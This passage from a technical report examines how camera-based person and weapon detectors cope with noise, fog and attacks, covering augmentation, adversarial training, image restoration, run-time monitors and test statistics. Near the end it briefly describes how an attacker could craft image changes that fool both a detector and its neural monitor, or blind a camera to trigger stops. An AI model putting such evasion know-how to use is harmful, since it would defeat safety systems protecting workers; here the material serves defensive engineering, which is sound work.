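People who receive mostly false alarms may develop alarm fatigue and begin to respond slowly or dismiss alarms without looking carefully. The alerts in Baltimore County create the conditions for this. If fewer than 1% of them require the police, a reviewer who cancelled every alert without looking would be right more than 99% of the time. A good record of cancelling false alerts therefore doesn't show that a reviewer would recognise a real gun.

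There is no sign that fatigue caused the Kenwood incident. The district's reviewers responded quickly and correctly, and the principal took the alert too seriously. How often each of them sees alerts may matter. The central team handles alerts from the whole county, so it gets a lot of practice but also sees most of the false ones. A principal may see an alert only occasionally, so each one is more alarming and she has less experience handling it.

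Fatigue could also affect the police. *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) reports that, according to the lawsuit, one officer at Kenwood remarked "It's the Omnilert" after the search. If officers come to expect false alarms, they may be less likely to draw their guns on innocent students, but they may also be slower to react when a gun is real. A district could measure this risk among its reviewers by occasionally inserting staged pictures of guns into the normal alerts and recording how many the reviewers cancel. The police would have to know about the test in advance so that they did not send armed officers to a school if a reviewer validated a staged picture.

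## Training and image restoration as remedies

If a detector misses people in noisy or foggy images, its owner can retrain it or clean the images before detection. Retraining can use images with random damage or images altered to make the detector fail. In published tests, training on random damage has usually reduced accuracy on clean images only slightly, while training against attacks has reduced it much more. Cleaning the images often improves detection on average but makes it worse on some frames.

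### Training on damaged pictures

Augmentation means altering the training pictures to give the detector more variety. The training program takes a clean picture with its hand-drawn boxes, applies a random corruption at a random strength and compares the detector's boxes with the original ones. It then adjusts the network's weights to reduce the error, and repeats this with many pictures. In symbols, the aim is

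min over θ of the average of L(Dθ(T(x)), y)

Here x is the picture, y the correct boxes, T a random alteration, Dθ the detector with weights θ, and L the loss, which measures the detector's error.

This method is weak against damage that the training did not include. Michaelis and colleagues cite earlier work on classifiers in which training on one corruption did not improve performance on others. A test that reuses the training corruptions therefore gives little evidence of robustness to new ones. *YOLO Object Detectors for Robotics* (2026), for example, describes training with blur, noise and brightness changes, then testing with one type of change at a time. Such a test can show which of these changes is hardest for the detector, but not how well it would work in snow or with a faulty cable.

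In 2019, Michaelis and colleagues trained detectors on style-transferred photographs rather than on the test corruptions. Style transfer gives a photograph the textures of a randomly chosen painting but keeps its main shapes, so the detector has to rely less on fine texture, which noise and blur easily destroy. The table lists Faster R-CNN's clean score first and its mean score under corruption second. The VOC scores are mAP50, and the others are mAP50:95.

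| Training pictures | PASCAL VOC | COCO | Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80.5 / 48.6 | 36.3 / 18.2 | 36.4 / 12.2 |
| Stylised only | 68.0 / 50.0 | 21.5 / 14.1 | 28.5 / 14.7 |
| Both | 80.4 / 56.2 | 34.6 / 20.4 | 36.3 / 17.2 |

Adding stylised copies of the training images improved the corrupted score on all three datasets and lowered the clean score by 0.1 to 1.7 points. Replacing the originals with the copies lowered the clean score by 8 to 15 points. In the densest simulated fog on Cityscapes, training on both originals and copies raised mAP from 18.7 to 26.2. Much of the problem remains, since the COCO detector still lost about 41% of its clean score under corruption.

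Newer augmentation methods mix several random image operations, or combine pictures by style or frequency. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) describes augmentation as a dominant approach that consistently improves robustness. *Bridging Multimodal Fusion and Expert Routing via Spectral Reliability Descriptors* (2026) reports that adding random blur and noise during training improved every detector tested on still aerial images of vehicles. With this training, the baseline detector had an mAP50 of 79.5% on clean images and kept an average of 92.0% of that score under degradation. If the test also used blur and noise, the 92.0% figure may be too optimistic for fog or compression.

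### Adversarial training

Adversarial training replaces the random damage with the worst change that the training program can find:

min over θ of the average of [max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(Dθ(x + δ), y)]

Here δ is the change to the picture and ε its maximum size. Training alternates between two steps:

1. **The inner search** holds the weights fixed. The program attacks its own detector, typically with a method such as PGD, and shrinks the change whenever it exceeds ε.
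2. **The outer update** holds the altered picture fixed and adjusts the weights so that the loss falls.

The search has to start again for each new batch of pictures because the weights have changed. With ten search steps, training takes roughly eleven times as much computation as usual. The finished detector runs at its normal speed.

Adversarial training can reduce accuracy on clean images, as the simple linear detector described earlier shows. An attacker could lower its score by 0.72 through tiny changes to 7,200 pixel values. Suppose the faint cues in those pixels add 0.3 to a worker's score in a clean image. The attack can subtract more than the cues add, so adversarial training teaches the detector to ignore those cues, which lowers the worker's clean score by 0.3.

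Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026), in *LipSSD*, measured this trade-off on still photographs from PASCAL VOC. They trained SSD, an older one-stage detector, against attacks on its labels and box positions. They also tested SLipSSD, a version designed to limit how strongly the network amplifies small changes. The table gives mAP50 on clean pictures and under four attacks. The training did not include the last two attacks, which hide objects and create false ones.

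| Detector | Clean | Label attack | Position attack | Hidden objects | False objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD, ordinary training | 78.7 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| SSD, adversarial training with batch normalisation | 46.6 | 7.5 | 24.9 | 21.9 | 22.5 |
| SSD, adversarial training without it | 64.1 | 16.8 | 33.3 | 33.1 | 32.6 |
| SLipSSD, adversarial training | 61.2 | 13.2 | 31.9 | 34.7 | 36.2 |

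Adversarial training raised mAP50 under the hiding attack from 0.9% to 33.1% but lowered it on clean frames by 14.6 points. If every frame mattered equally and mAP50 were the only measure, the gain would outweigh the loss only if more than about 31% of frames were under attack. An attacked frame may matter far more than an ordinary one, but almost all the frames a machine guard processes are ordinary.

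How much accuracy a detector loses on clean images also depends on the training method. Batch normalisation, a common step that rescales the signals inside a network, accounted for much of the loss in the second row. According to *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026), RobustDet, a detector that treats clean and attacked images differently, scored better on both than two adversarial training schemes. It did not recover all the mAP lost to attacks, though.

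Results from related tasks support both points. In *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026), two networks that identify where a picture was taken lost 9.5 and 6.9 points of clean accuracy after three rounds of ordinary adversarial training, compared with 2.2 and 1.4 points for a modified method. *FrameShield* (2025) reports that adversarial training lowered the clean accuracy of a system that looks for unusual events in video.

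Adversarial training protects only against changes of roughly the kind and size used in training. Lébé and colleagues allowed a total change of 5, measured as the square root of the sum of squared changes. Spread evenly over a 300 × 300 colour picture, that is about 1% of the brightness range per value. A printed A4 sheet one metre from a camera with a 90° view covers about 31 × 45 pixels of such a picture. If the sheet changes every value in that area by half the brightness range, the total change is about 32, more than six times the limit. Adversarial training also can't be expected to help in fog, because *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* found no correlation between robustness to attacks and robustness to corruptions.

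### Cleaning the picture before detection

A restoration program estimates what the undamaged picture looked like and passes that estimate to the detector. The simplest denoiser is a Gaussian filter, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood. BM3D finds similar blocks in the picture and filters them together. DnCNN is a neural network that estimates the noise and subtracts it. An autoencoder is a network that compresses the picture and then rebuilds it, ideally without the noise.

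Averaging filters can erase small objects because they smooth out faint detail along with noise. An unweighted average over 3 × 3 pixels reduces independent noise to a third, but it reduces the contrast of a single bright pixel to a ninth. The inside of a large figure keeps nearly all its contrast. A filter can therefore make a nearby worker clearer while removing the few pixels that distinguish a distant one from the background.

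A detector can amplify small errors in the restored picture. In *Delving into Cascaded Instability*, Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how strongly two networks react to small changes in hazy pictures. The restorer's output changed 1 to 3.5 times as much as its input, and the ratio for the detector, YOLOv8, was nearly ten times larger. If the restorer doubles a small disturbance and the detector multiplies it by 20, the combined effect is 40-fold. The comparison is only approximate because the restorer outputs pixels and the detector outputs boxes and scores, which have different units.

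Zhao and colleagues therefore train one network for both tasks. The detector and the restorer share the early layers, and the training minimises

detection loss + λ × restoration loss

where λ sets the weight of the restoration task. They report better detection in haze and low light than with a separate restorer. An installed system would presumably not need the restoration output, so the method could avoid much of the extra computing time.

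### The 2026 test of denoising and retraining

*Evaluating the Impact of Gaussian Noise on YOLO-Based Object Detection* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, tests five medium-sized YOLO versions, from YOLOv8m to YOLOv12m, using a small set of 1,339 still images of people and lookalikes such as statues and mannequins. About 200 of the images formed the test set. The noise was moderate, with a standard deviation σ of up to 30 on the 0 to 255 brightness scale. By PSNR, σ = 30 falls between severities 1 and 3 of the standard Gaussian noise test.

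For each noise level, the researchers denoised the images and retrained the detectors on them. The table gives precision / recall / mAP50 in percent. The middle column shows results without denoising, and the last shows results after Gaussian filtering and retraining.

| Detector | Clean | σ = 30, no denoising | σ = 30, filter and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8m | 90.6 / 85.7 / 89.9 | 90.0 / 83.1 / 86.8 | 90.1 / 81.9 / 84.4 |
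| YOLOv9m | 88.6 / 85.5 / 88.5 | 88.9 / 81.7 / 86.5 | 85.5 / 79.4 / 84.6 |
| YOLOv10m | 90.1 / 84.8 / 87.7 | 87.9 / 80.6 / 84.8 | 89.8 / 78.9 / 83.6 |
| YOLOv11m | 90.5 / 86.3 / 88.3 | 88.1 / 79.7 / 84.3 | 87.3 / 79.5 / 83.2 |
| YOLOv12m | 91.9 / 85.1 / 89.1 | 87.6 / 79.5 / 86.5 | 86.0 / 80.7 / 83.6 |
| Mean | 90.4 / 85.5 / 88.7 | 88.5 / 80.9 / 85.8 | 87.7 / 80.1 / 83.9 |

Noise lowered average recall by 4.5 points and precision by 1.9, and adding the filter and retraining lowered both slightly further. Average F1, which the preprint calculates separately at a confidence threshold of 0.25, fell from 78.2% on clean images to 74.0% with noise and 73.3% after filtering and retraining.

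The preprint's figures contradict its conclusion that denoising and retraining recover a substantial part of the lost accuracy. Averaged over all noisy levels and all five detectors, every denoiser lowered mAP50 compared with no denoising: BM3D by 0.5 points, the Gaussian filter by 0.9, DnCNN by 1.3, a tuned autoencoder by 3.2 and a plain autoencoder by 3.5. The Gaussian filter helped on average only at σ = 1, by 0.3 points. With about 200 test images, differences of half a point could easily be chance, but the autoencoders' losses are harder to attribute to chance.

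The preprint's design does not make it possible to compare the gain from denoising with the gain from retraining. That would require results at each noise level for no treatment, denoising alone, retraining alone, and both. The preprint gives results for both treatments together and for a "no-denoising baseline". It describes this baseline as retrained, but the baseline's figures match the preprint's figures for detectors trained only on clean pictures.

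The figures may come from separate training runs. YOLOv11m's recall is 86.3% on clean pictures, 83.7% at σ = 1, 81.0% at σ = 5 and 83.3% at σ = 20, but noise of σ = 1 is almost invisible and should barely affect an unchanged detector. If the baseline was retrained on noisy pictures, denoising added nothing to that training; if it wasn't, denoising and retraining together did worse than leaving the detector alone. In either case, the results don't support adding one of these denoisers to a camera.

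The preprint also repeats the clean-picture results in both tables, so it doesn't show whether the filter would harm a good picture.

### When restoration helps and when it harms

Restoration has worked better in other recent studies, especially where the damage was greater. *CoRE-UIR* (2026) reports that a restorer recovered 75.7% of the mAP50 that a YOLO11s detector trained only on clean images had lost on artificially damaged aerial images. The restorer also helped on aerial images with real damage. In *Rethinking Satellite Image Restoration for Onboard AI* (2026), a lightweight restorer almost fully reversed a 2.6% loss on satellite images. In the 2026 denoising preprint, the noise had lowered mAP50 by less than 3 points on average, so there was little to recover.

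*BioDet* (2025), which detects industrial parts, reduces the risk of degrading good images by brightening only those below a brightness threshold. On a poorly lit dataset, detection improved by 13.6% and 17.3% with two versions of the system. The system also cropped out the background, so the gain cannot be attributed to brightening alone.

Restoration can improve a detector's average performance but worsen its results on individual images. Pham (2026), in *TaskGuard*, corrupted 200 COCO images with noise, motion blur, rain and defocus at three strengths each, then restored them with a network trained for that type of corruption. In 18.1% of the 2,400 cases, restoration lowered YOLO11s's F1 for the image or made it miss more objects. In one example, the detector correctly identified a cow in the corrupted image but called it a horse, with higher confidence, in the restored one. In another,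 it reported a car that did not exist. Restoring every image still gave the best overall average precision.

Pham's program estimates whether each restoration will help and otherwise keeps the original. On three types of damage it had not trained on, it reduced the share of harmful restorations from 18.3% to 11.6% and kept 98.8% of the average precision. On 198 real rainy street pictures, removing the rain from all of them raised average precision from 35.8% to 38.2% and harmed only six pictures by the same measure. Tests with artificial rain may therefore exaggerate the danger of restoration, although this sample is small.

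For an alarm, harm from restoration matters most when it repeats across frames. A restorer that adds the same false shape to every frame of a still scene would produce a lasting false detection, which voting across frames cannot remove. These studies used separate pictures, so they don't measure that risk.

The evidence on small objects is mixed as well. *Can Optical Denoising Clean Sonar Images?* (2025) tested nine denoisers with four detectors on sonar images. Eight of the denoisers generally improved detection of small objects, although the overall benefit varied with the detector. *Degradation-Aware All-in-One Image Restoration via Latent Prior Encoding* (2025) reports an average precision of 44.9% for small objects after restoration, compared with 41.8% for another restorer. But it reports only 30.8% for medium objects and 35.1% for large ones, an unusual order that needs explaining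 before anyone relies on the result.

*SAVeD* (2025) reports that, compared with an established method of preparing frames, denoising video improved fish detection where fish were rare but worsened it where they were plentiful. Sonar footage of fish differs greatly from a view of a loading bay, so a site should count how many distant workers its own detector finds before and after restoration.

### Computing time per frame

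Augmentation and adversarial training add no time per frame, because they change the detector's weights without changing how much calculation it does. Lébé and colleagues' design also adds no time in use, though it took about twice as long to train as an ordinary SSD. A separate restorer does add time, because it has to process each frame before the detector can start.

The DnCNN network in the denoising preprint has 17 layers, most of them with 64 channels and 3 × 3 filters. A network with these dimensions needs about 556,000 multiplications per pixel, or 228 billion for a 640 × 640 image. At 25 frames a second, that is 5.7 trillion multiplications a second before detection begins. A Gaussian filter needs a tiny fraction of this.

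Pham's check adds computation because it runs the detector on both the damaged and the restored picture, then calculates how changes to the damaged picture would affect the detector's loss. A small computer might have to skip frames to keep up, so a restorer that improves recall per frame could still delay the alarm. The installer should test the complete chain on the computer that will run it.

### Whether findings on classifiers apply to detectors

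A broad survey tested many attacks and defences on image classifiers for handwritten digits and small colour photographs. Every defence lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures, and none worked against all the attacks. The survey also took maximum failure rates from safety standards, including a limit of one life-threatening failure per billion seconds, and all the networks exceeded these rates by many orders of magnitude.

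The first finding applies only partly to detectors. Adversarial training has clearly lowered their accuracy on clean pictures too, but other remedies have barely reduced it. Adding stylised training pictures lowered the clean score of Michaelis and colleagues' detector by 0.1 points on two of three datasets. Without adversarial training, Lébé and colleagues' SLipSSD scored 80.0% on clean street pictures, and the ordinary SSD scored 79.8%. Under a weak attack on labels, SLipSSD scored 53.8% and the SSD 22.9%. On PASCAL VOC, however, the same design lowered the clean score from 78.7% to 65.1%, so the loss of clean accuracy depends on the task as well as the remedy.

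The survey's failure rates are harder to apply to a camera alarm because they divide the number of wrong answers by the computing time. A slower defence can therefore look safer without making fewer mistakes, and the survey attributes most of the measured improvement to the extra computing time. It also tested attacks on only 100 pictures per network, far too few to demonstrate a failure rate as low as the limit even if every answer had been correct.

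None of the detector studies discussed here measures dangerous failures per hour of operation, so they cannot show that a remedy meets a limit on that rate. A remedy that raises mAP on corrupted images is worth testing on site video, where the installer can count missed events and false alarms.

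## Checking during operation whether the detector can be trusted

If a detector misses everyone in a yard, it returns the same empty list as it would for an empty yard, so the alarm rule treats both cases as safe. A run-time monitor is a separate check that estimates, during operation, whether the picture or the detector can be trusted.

Monitoring a detector's confidence scores can fail to reveal missed objects, because each score belongs to a box. *TRIM* (2026), which concerns detectors that use laser scanners, points out that a missed object may leave no candidate box. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, tested whether a detector's confidence could separate damaged COCO pictures from clean ones. With a threshold that flagged 5% of the clean pictures, even the best confidence signal missed 90% of the mildly damaged pictures and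 53% of the most severely damaged ones.

### What a monitor can measure

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier et al., 2026) studies monitors for a system that finds the runway during landing. It distinguishes between checks on operating conditions, checks for unfamiliar data and checks for model failures. For a fixed camera, most checks on operating conditions assess the image.

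| What the monitor judges | Failure it can overlook | Needless warning it can give |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to the picture | The detector misses a crouching worker in a sharp picture | Slight noise that does not affect detection |
| Unfamiliarity | The detector misses someone in an ordinary scene | A new forklift in an unusual colour |
| Likelihood of a missed object | A kind of miss that was absent from its training | A difficult scene in which the detector found everyone |

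Dario and colleagues explain that an image's unfamiliarity is only a rough guide to error, because a model can handle some new images and fail on familiar ones. They also describe a monitor that looks for detections that suddenly vanish or change their label. This could reveal an error when the detector loses track of a worker in the middle of the floor, but not when it never detected the worker.

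### Predicting that the detector has missed someone

Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, built a monitor (KGFP) that predicts whether YOLOv8l, a large one-stage detector, has missed a person. It compares the detector's internal features with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision network that learned from unlabelled pictures:

1. The monitor takes YOLOv8l's features at three scales, which correspond to small, medium and large objects.
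2. DINO summarises the same picture in 768 numbers.
3. A small trained network combines this information and produces two vectors of 64 numbers each, one for the detector and one for DINO.
4. The monitor measures the angle between the vectors and rejects the picture if the angle is too large.

It calculates the cosine of the angle θ between the vectors u and v:

cos θ = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The monitor rejects a picture when the angle between the two vectors exceeds about 32.5°, which means its cosine is below the threshold of 0.843. The angle indicates whether the detector can be trusted only because of the training. A program checked whether YOLOv8l had found every person in each COCO training picture. Training then pushed the two vectors together for "safe" pictures and apart for "unsafe" ones, in which the detector had missed at least one person.

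Two unrelated vectors of 64 numbers are usually almost perpendicular, so Zimmermann and colleagues expect a picture that confuses either network to produce a warning by default. The table shows how well this worked, measured by the share of people the detector found in the pictures each monitor accepted. The last column gives the best result among several monitors that measure unfamiliarity.

| Test pictures | No monitor | KGFP | Best unfamiliarity monitor |
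|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 64.3% | 84.5% | 65.5% |
| Rain, snow and fog | 66.1% | 71.4% | 68.3% |
| Sketches | 24.9% | 29.5% | 34.1% |
| Average of six shifted domains | 29.1% | 34.2% | 32.8% |

On ordinary COCO pictures, the unfamiliarity monitors did barely better than rejecting pictures at random, which would leave recall at about 64.3%. KGFP had the advantage of learning from examples of missed people, but a simpler classifier trained on the same examples, but given only DINO's summary, reached just 69.1%, so the detector's own features clearly helped. The angle mattered much less, since recall was still 83.7% with an ordinary classification layer in its place.

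The results on the shifted domains are less encouraging. Five of the six domains consist of cartoons, sketches, paintings, handmade objects and tattoos, so the 34.2% average is of little use for judging a safety camera. The sixth, weather pictures, is more relevant, and the detector still missed 28.6% of the people in the weather pictures that KGFP accepted. The paper's conclusion claims 85% recall on new domains as well as on COCO, but its own results contradict this.

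### Recall among accepted pictures

These results use a threshold set for a false-positive rate of 5%. A positive here is a whole picture that the monitor flags as unsafe, so true negatives are easy to count, unlike in object detection:

false-positive rate = safe pictures rejected / all safe pictures

A false-alarm rate of 5% means that the monitor rejects 5% of the safe pictures, not 5% of all pictures. If half the pictures were unsafe and the monitor caught 70% of those, it would reject 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 70% = 37.5% of all pictures.

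Zimmermann and colleagues do not give the share of pictures rejected, but their recall figures set a minimum for the share of people in those pictures. Let A be the share of all people who appear in accepted pictures. The detector finds 84.5% of these people, and it cannot find more people there than it finds in the whole collection:

0.845 × A ≤ 0.643, so A ≤ 0.76

Therefore, at least 24% of the people are in rejected pictures. The real share is probably higher, because the detector must also have found some of the people in those pictures. The next table shows a possible case with 1,000 people, 400 of them in rejected pictures.

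| Pictures | People | Detected | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 600 | 507 | 93 |
| Rejected | 400 | 136 | 264 |
| All | 1,000 | 643 | 357 |

Recall among accepted pictures is 507/600, or 84.5%. If the system ignored the rejected pictures, it would respond to only 507 of the 1,000 people, fewer than the 643 it would find without a monitor. If it stopped the machine for every rejected picture, it would protect 907. The monitor doesn't detect people itself, so its benefit depends entirely on what the system does after a rejection.

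If every rejection triggered a safe response, the share of people left unprotected on COCO would fall from 35.7% to at most 11.8%. This limit is 15.5% of the people in accepted pictures, who make up at most 76% of the total. Those left unprotected could still be in danger without any warning.

The 5% rate may not hold at a real site either. The researchers set the threshold on COCO training images, which YOLOv8l had already learned from, and kept it unchanged for the shifted domains. A detector usually makes different errors on images it has not seen. The tests also used still images, so they don't show how long a false rejection would last in video.

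### Measuring damage to the picture

Becker and colleagues, whose classification of image damage appeared earlier, trained a monitor to recognise damage without examples of detector failures. The monitor uses features from several layers of a detector's backbone to turn each picture into a point in a feature space. Training moves the points for different pictures closer together if they have the same combination of damage, such as blur followed by compression, and further apart if their damage differs. The researchers call this arrangement a degradation manifold. Clean pictures form a group in it, and the monitor measures how far a new picture lies from the centre of that group.

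The monitor was tested on COCO with mixed corruptions that differed from those in training. The table gives results for the version with YOLOv10-m. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen damaged picture gets a higher damage score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would give 50%.

| Severity | AUROC | Damaged pictures missed at 5% false warnings | False warnings when it catches 95% of damaged pictures |
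|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.6% | 26.3% | 57.1% |
| 2 | 89.7% | 19.7% | 35.2% |
| 3 | 89.8% | 21.0% | 39.0% |
| 4 | 95.3% | 12.1% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 97.1% | 8.8% | 8.8% |

Even with an AUROC near 90%, the monitor would have to flag 39% of clean pictures to catch 95% of those damaged at severity 3. False alarms are a bigger problem when damage is rare. If 1% of a camera's pictures are damaged, and the monitor catches 80% of them and flags 5% of the clean ones, only about one warning in seven is correct.

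The average also hides large differences between types of damage. The monitor detected noise almost perfectly but could hardly tell pictures with mild spatter, which resembles drops on the lens, from clean ones (55%). In a separate test, it could not detect darkening at the four lower levels (AUROC 49% to 51%). This is worrying because low light did more harm than any other condition in the drone tests by Vinaykumar and Kamasani. However, their dark pictures also contained added sensor noise, which this monitor might have detected.

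On real driving pictures in heavy snow, heavy rain or dense fog, the monitor's AUROC ranged from 64% to 91%, and from 72% to 97% after training with artificial weather. The researchers had removed some doubtful pictures by hand, such as "rainy" scenes with only a wet road. In light snow, the monitor scored 51% without weather training, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Becker and colleagues found that the types and levels of damage the monitor recognised more easily tended to reduce mAP more (a rank correlation of 0.85). They do not present the damage score as a prediction that the detector will fail, and it is a weak guide to how the detector will perform on any single picture. The monitor runs quickly, adding 0.67 milliseconds to the detector's 4.87. A new camera may require a new threshold.

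### A health score for the camera

Aher (2026), in *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis*, describes a monitor for driver-assistance cameras. A separate network estimates the severity s of twelve kinds of damage on a scale from 0 to 1 and combines them into a health score:

H = (1 − s₁)^a₁ × (1 − s₂)^a₂ × … × (1 − s₁₂)^a₁₂

The exponents a reflect how dangerous Aher considers each kind of damage. Because the terms are multiplied, one serious fault can lower the score sharply even when everything else is fine. A blocked lens has an exponent of 1.84, so a severity of 0.3 gives a health of 0.52, which counts as "critical". Compression has an exponent of 0.76, so the same severity gives a health of 0.76, which is only "degraded".

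On street images from the KITTI driving dataset with artificial damage, the network's average error in estimating health was 0.064. The correct values came from the same formula, so this error shows how closely the network reproduces the formula's result, not whether the formula measures danger correctly.

The monitor also gave early warnings, on average 0.47 severity units before YOLOv8n had lost a fifth of its mAP. These units measure image degradation rather than time. Fog may take an hour to thicken by that amount, while a hand can cover a lens at once. A very sensitive monitor will always appear early by this measure, and this one warned about all twelve kinds of damage, although the detector lost a fifth of its mAP in only seven of them.

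The problem is clear with compression, where the lead of 0.90 means that the monitor warned at a severity of 0.1 or less. By Aher's own formula, health at a severity of 0.1 should be 0.92, well above the warning threshold of 0.8, so the monitor apparently warned when the picture was still nearly perfect.

On real pictures of fog, rain and snow, the monitor reached a balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the classes) of 84.2% without further training. Aher gives no rate of false warnings on clean pictures, so an operator couldn't estimate from this study how often the monitor would interrupt normal work.

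### What should follow a warning

The right response depends on how quickly harm could occur and whether the site has a safe state. A robot arm can stop, but a fence or shop entrance has no safe state because switching off the camera there doesn't make anyone safer.

| Response | Where it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stop or slow the machine | A person could be hurt within seconds | Lost production, and pressure on staff to disable the monitor |
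| Switch to another sensor | A second sensor covers the same area | The second sensor may have the same fault |
| Call a person | A guard can look or walk there in time | Slow, and the guard may see the same bad picture |
| Report a fault | Dirt or ageing develops slowly | No protection until someone repairs it |

A system can combine these responses, depending on how bad the picture is. Aher proposes milder measures when the camera is degraded, such as keeping a greater distance from the car in front, and handing control to the driver or stopping safely when its condition is critical. A factory could slow a robot when the picture begins to deteriorate and stop it when the picture gets much worse. The robot should return to full speed only after the picture has stayed good for a while. If a single threshold decided both when the robot stops and when it resumes, passing shadows could make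 it stop and start repeatedly.

For a weapon or intruder alarm, the warning needs to state that the camera may be unable to see, not that it has detected a threat. Otherwise, fog on a lens could bring armed officers to a school. If the warning concerns a smoke camera, operators should rely on any conventional smoke alarms and send someone to clean or repair the camera.

The system must also respond if the monitor stops working. A crashed monitor gives no warnings, so the system could mistake a crash for a long period of perfect images. The monitor should therefore send a regular signal that it is running, and the system should treat a missing signal as a warning.

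### What false warnings cost

Suppose a camera guards a robot during an eight-hour shift. The monitor judges one picture a second, wrongly rejects 5% of good pictures, and each rejection stops the robot for two minutes while someone checks the area and restarts it. If the errors are independent, the robot runs for an average of 20 seconds between false stops:

share of time running = 20 / (20 + 120) = 14%

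Nobody would accept this, although 5% is the rate at which both KGFP and the degradation monitor report their main error figures. Now suppose the robot stops only after three rejections in a row. By the formula for successive hits given earlier, the average wait between false stops rises to about 8,420 seconds, or 2.3 hours:

share of time running = 8,420 / (8,420 + 120) = 98.6%

The false stops now take up about seven minutes per shift. The trade-off is that the robot keeps moving for two more seconds after the picture goes bad, so the danger zone would have to be about three metres deeper to allow for someone walking towards the robot.

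False rejections are also unlikely to be independent. If low sun on the floor triggers the monitor for 24 minutes of every shift, the rate is still 5%, but waiting for three rejections does not prevent that downtime. An installer should therefore record how long false warnings last over several normal weeks before connecting the monitor to the machine.

### Whether the monitor adds independent protection

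A monitor protects best if it works when the detector fails. Suppose the picture is good 90% of the time and bad 10% of the time. In good pictures, the detector and the monitor each fail in 1% of cases, and in bad pictures each fails in 90%. Each then has an overall failure rate of about 10%. If the failures were independent, both would fail together 1% of the time. In fact, they do so far more often:

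0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.90² = 8.1%

All three monitors from 2026 assess the picture that the detector receives, so they cannot detect what the camera has left out. If someone turns the camera towards a wall, the picture may still be sharp, and if the video freezes on a clear day, every repeated frame looks normal. The timing and signature checks described earlier cover some of these cases and should run alongside the monitor.

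KGFP and the degradation monitor also use a detector's internal features. These can reveal problems that the image alone does not show, but using them makes the check depend on the detector. DINO makes KGFP partly independent of the detector. Aher's monitor uses its own network, so a memory fault in the detector would not directly affect the monitor, but the monitor would not detect the fault either.

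A monitor that is itself a neural network can also be a target. An attacker who knows both models can search for a change that lowers the detector's score for people and the monitor's warning score together:

minimise (person score + λ × warning score)

where λ sets how much weight the search gives to avoiding a warning. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that a perturbation designed to fool both YOLOv8 and DINO could evade their monitor. They have published their code and models, which helps other researchers but also lets an attacker prepare against an unchanged copy. Having to fool two networks may still make an attack harder. None of the three studies measured this.

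An attacker may also want to trigger warnings, to exploit the response meant to protect workers when a camera is blinded. Shining a lamp into the lens could stop a production line or send a guard to the wrong gate. The system should therefore log repeated warnings, and the installer should make the camera hard to reach.

A simple check that needs no second network is to place a life-size figure at the far edge of the view, outside the alarm zone, and have the system confirm that the detector still finds it. If the figure's bounding box disappears, something between the scene and the detector has failed. A lamp beside the figure that blinks in an unpredictable pattern could also reveal frozen or replayed video. However, the figure tests only one spot, and a detector may still find it while missing a worker who is crouching or half hidden.

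A second sensor is more independent if it works on a different principle. *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* (Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues) describes a safety stop for a robot arm that uses three ceiling cameras to view the arm from different angles. On a test set with deliberately difficult scenes, the person detector missed 1,897 of 7,532 labelled people, about a quarter. Problem cases included someone tying a shoe and someone hidden behind a box.

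As a fallback, Kurzidem and colleagues added conventional motion detection, which does not need to recognise a human shape. It could detect the person tying a shoe, but it may miss someone who stands still or lies unconscious. Because it uses the same cameras as the detector, darkness or a frozen picture could disable both. They do not report how many people it found that the detector had missed.

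They also recommend combining different kinds of sensors, such as cameras, laser scanners and ultrasonic sensors. If either of two sensors can stop the machine, and each independently misses 10% of people, together they miss only 1%. But false stops add up, so two sensors that each cause one a day will together cause nearly two.

Light barriers and safety cages already protect workers without using a neural network, but they restrict how people and robots can share a space. A site could keep a light barrier as the fallback. As long as the monitor accepts the camera images, people could enter the area and the robot would respond to the camera. If the monitor issued a warning, the robot would stop, and it would restart only once the area was empty and the barrier was active.

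## How robustness is tested and what the rules require

An installer who wants to rely on a camera instead of a light barrier has to show that the camera very rarely misses anyone. Even a test with no misses can be weak evidence if it had few trials or left out the conditions in which detectors fail.

### How many trials a low miss rate takes

Suppose a detector misses each person with probability p. The chance of no misses in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

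(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

A hundred trials without a miss support a miss rate of no more than about 3%. Supporting a rate of no more than one in a thousand takes about 3,000 trials without a miss.

A good detector can fail such a test by bad luck. The tests in the table all support a bound of one miss in a thousand but allow different numbers of misses. The last column gives the chance of passing for a detector that misses one person in 10,000 on average.

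| Misses allowed | Trials needed | Chance that the good detector passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 74% |
| 1 | 4,700 | 92% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 97% |
| 3 | 7,800 | 99% |

The tester has to choose the row before starting, because adding trials after every miss until the result is a pass gives a poor detector extra chances. If the supplier retrains the detector after a miss, the new version needs a new test.

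The bound also applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. If 30 of the 3,000 trials took place in fog, the bound on the miss rate in fog is just under 10%, even though the detector missed nobody. Showing a miss rate below one in a thousand for each of five conditions would take 15,000 trials.

### Why 3,000 frames are not 3,000 trials

A camera running at 25 frames a second records 3,000 frames in two minutes, but a detector's hits and misses tend to repeat from frame to frame, as described earlier. Statisticians allow for this with an effective number of trials:

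effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

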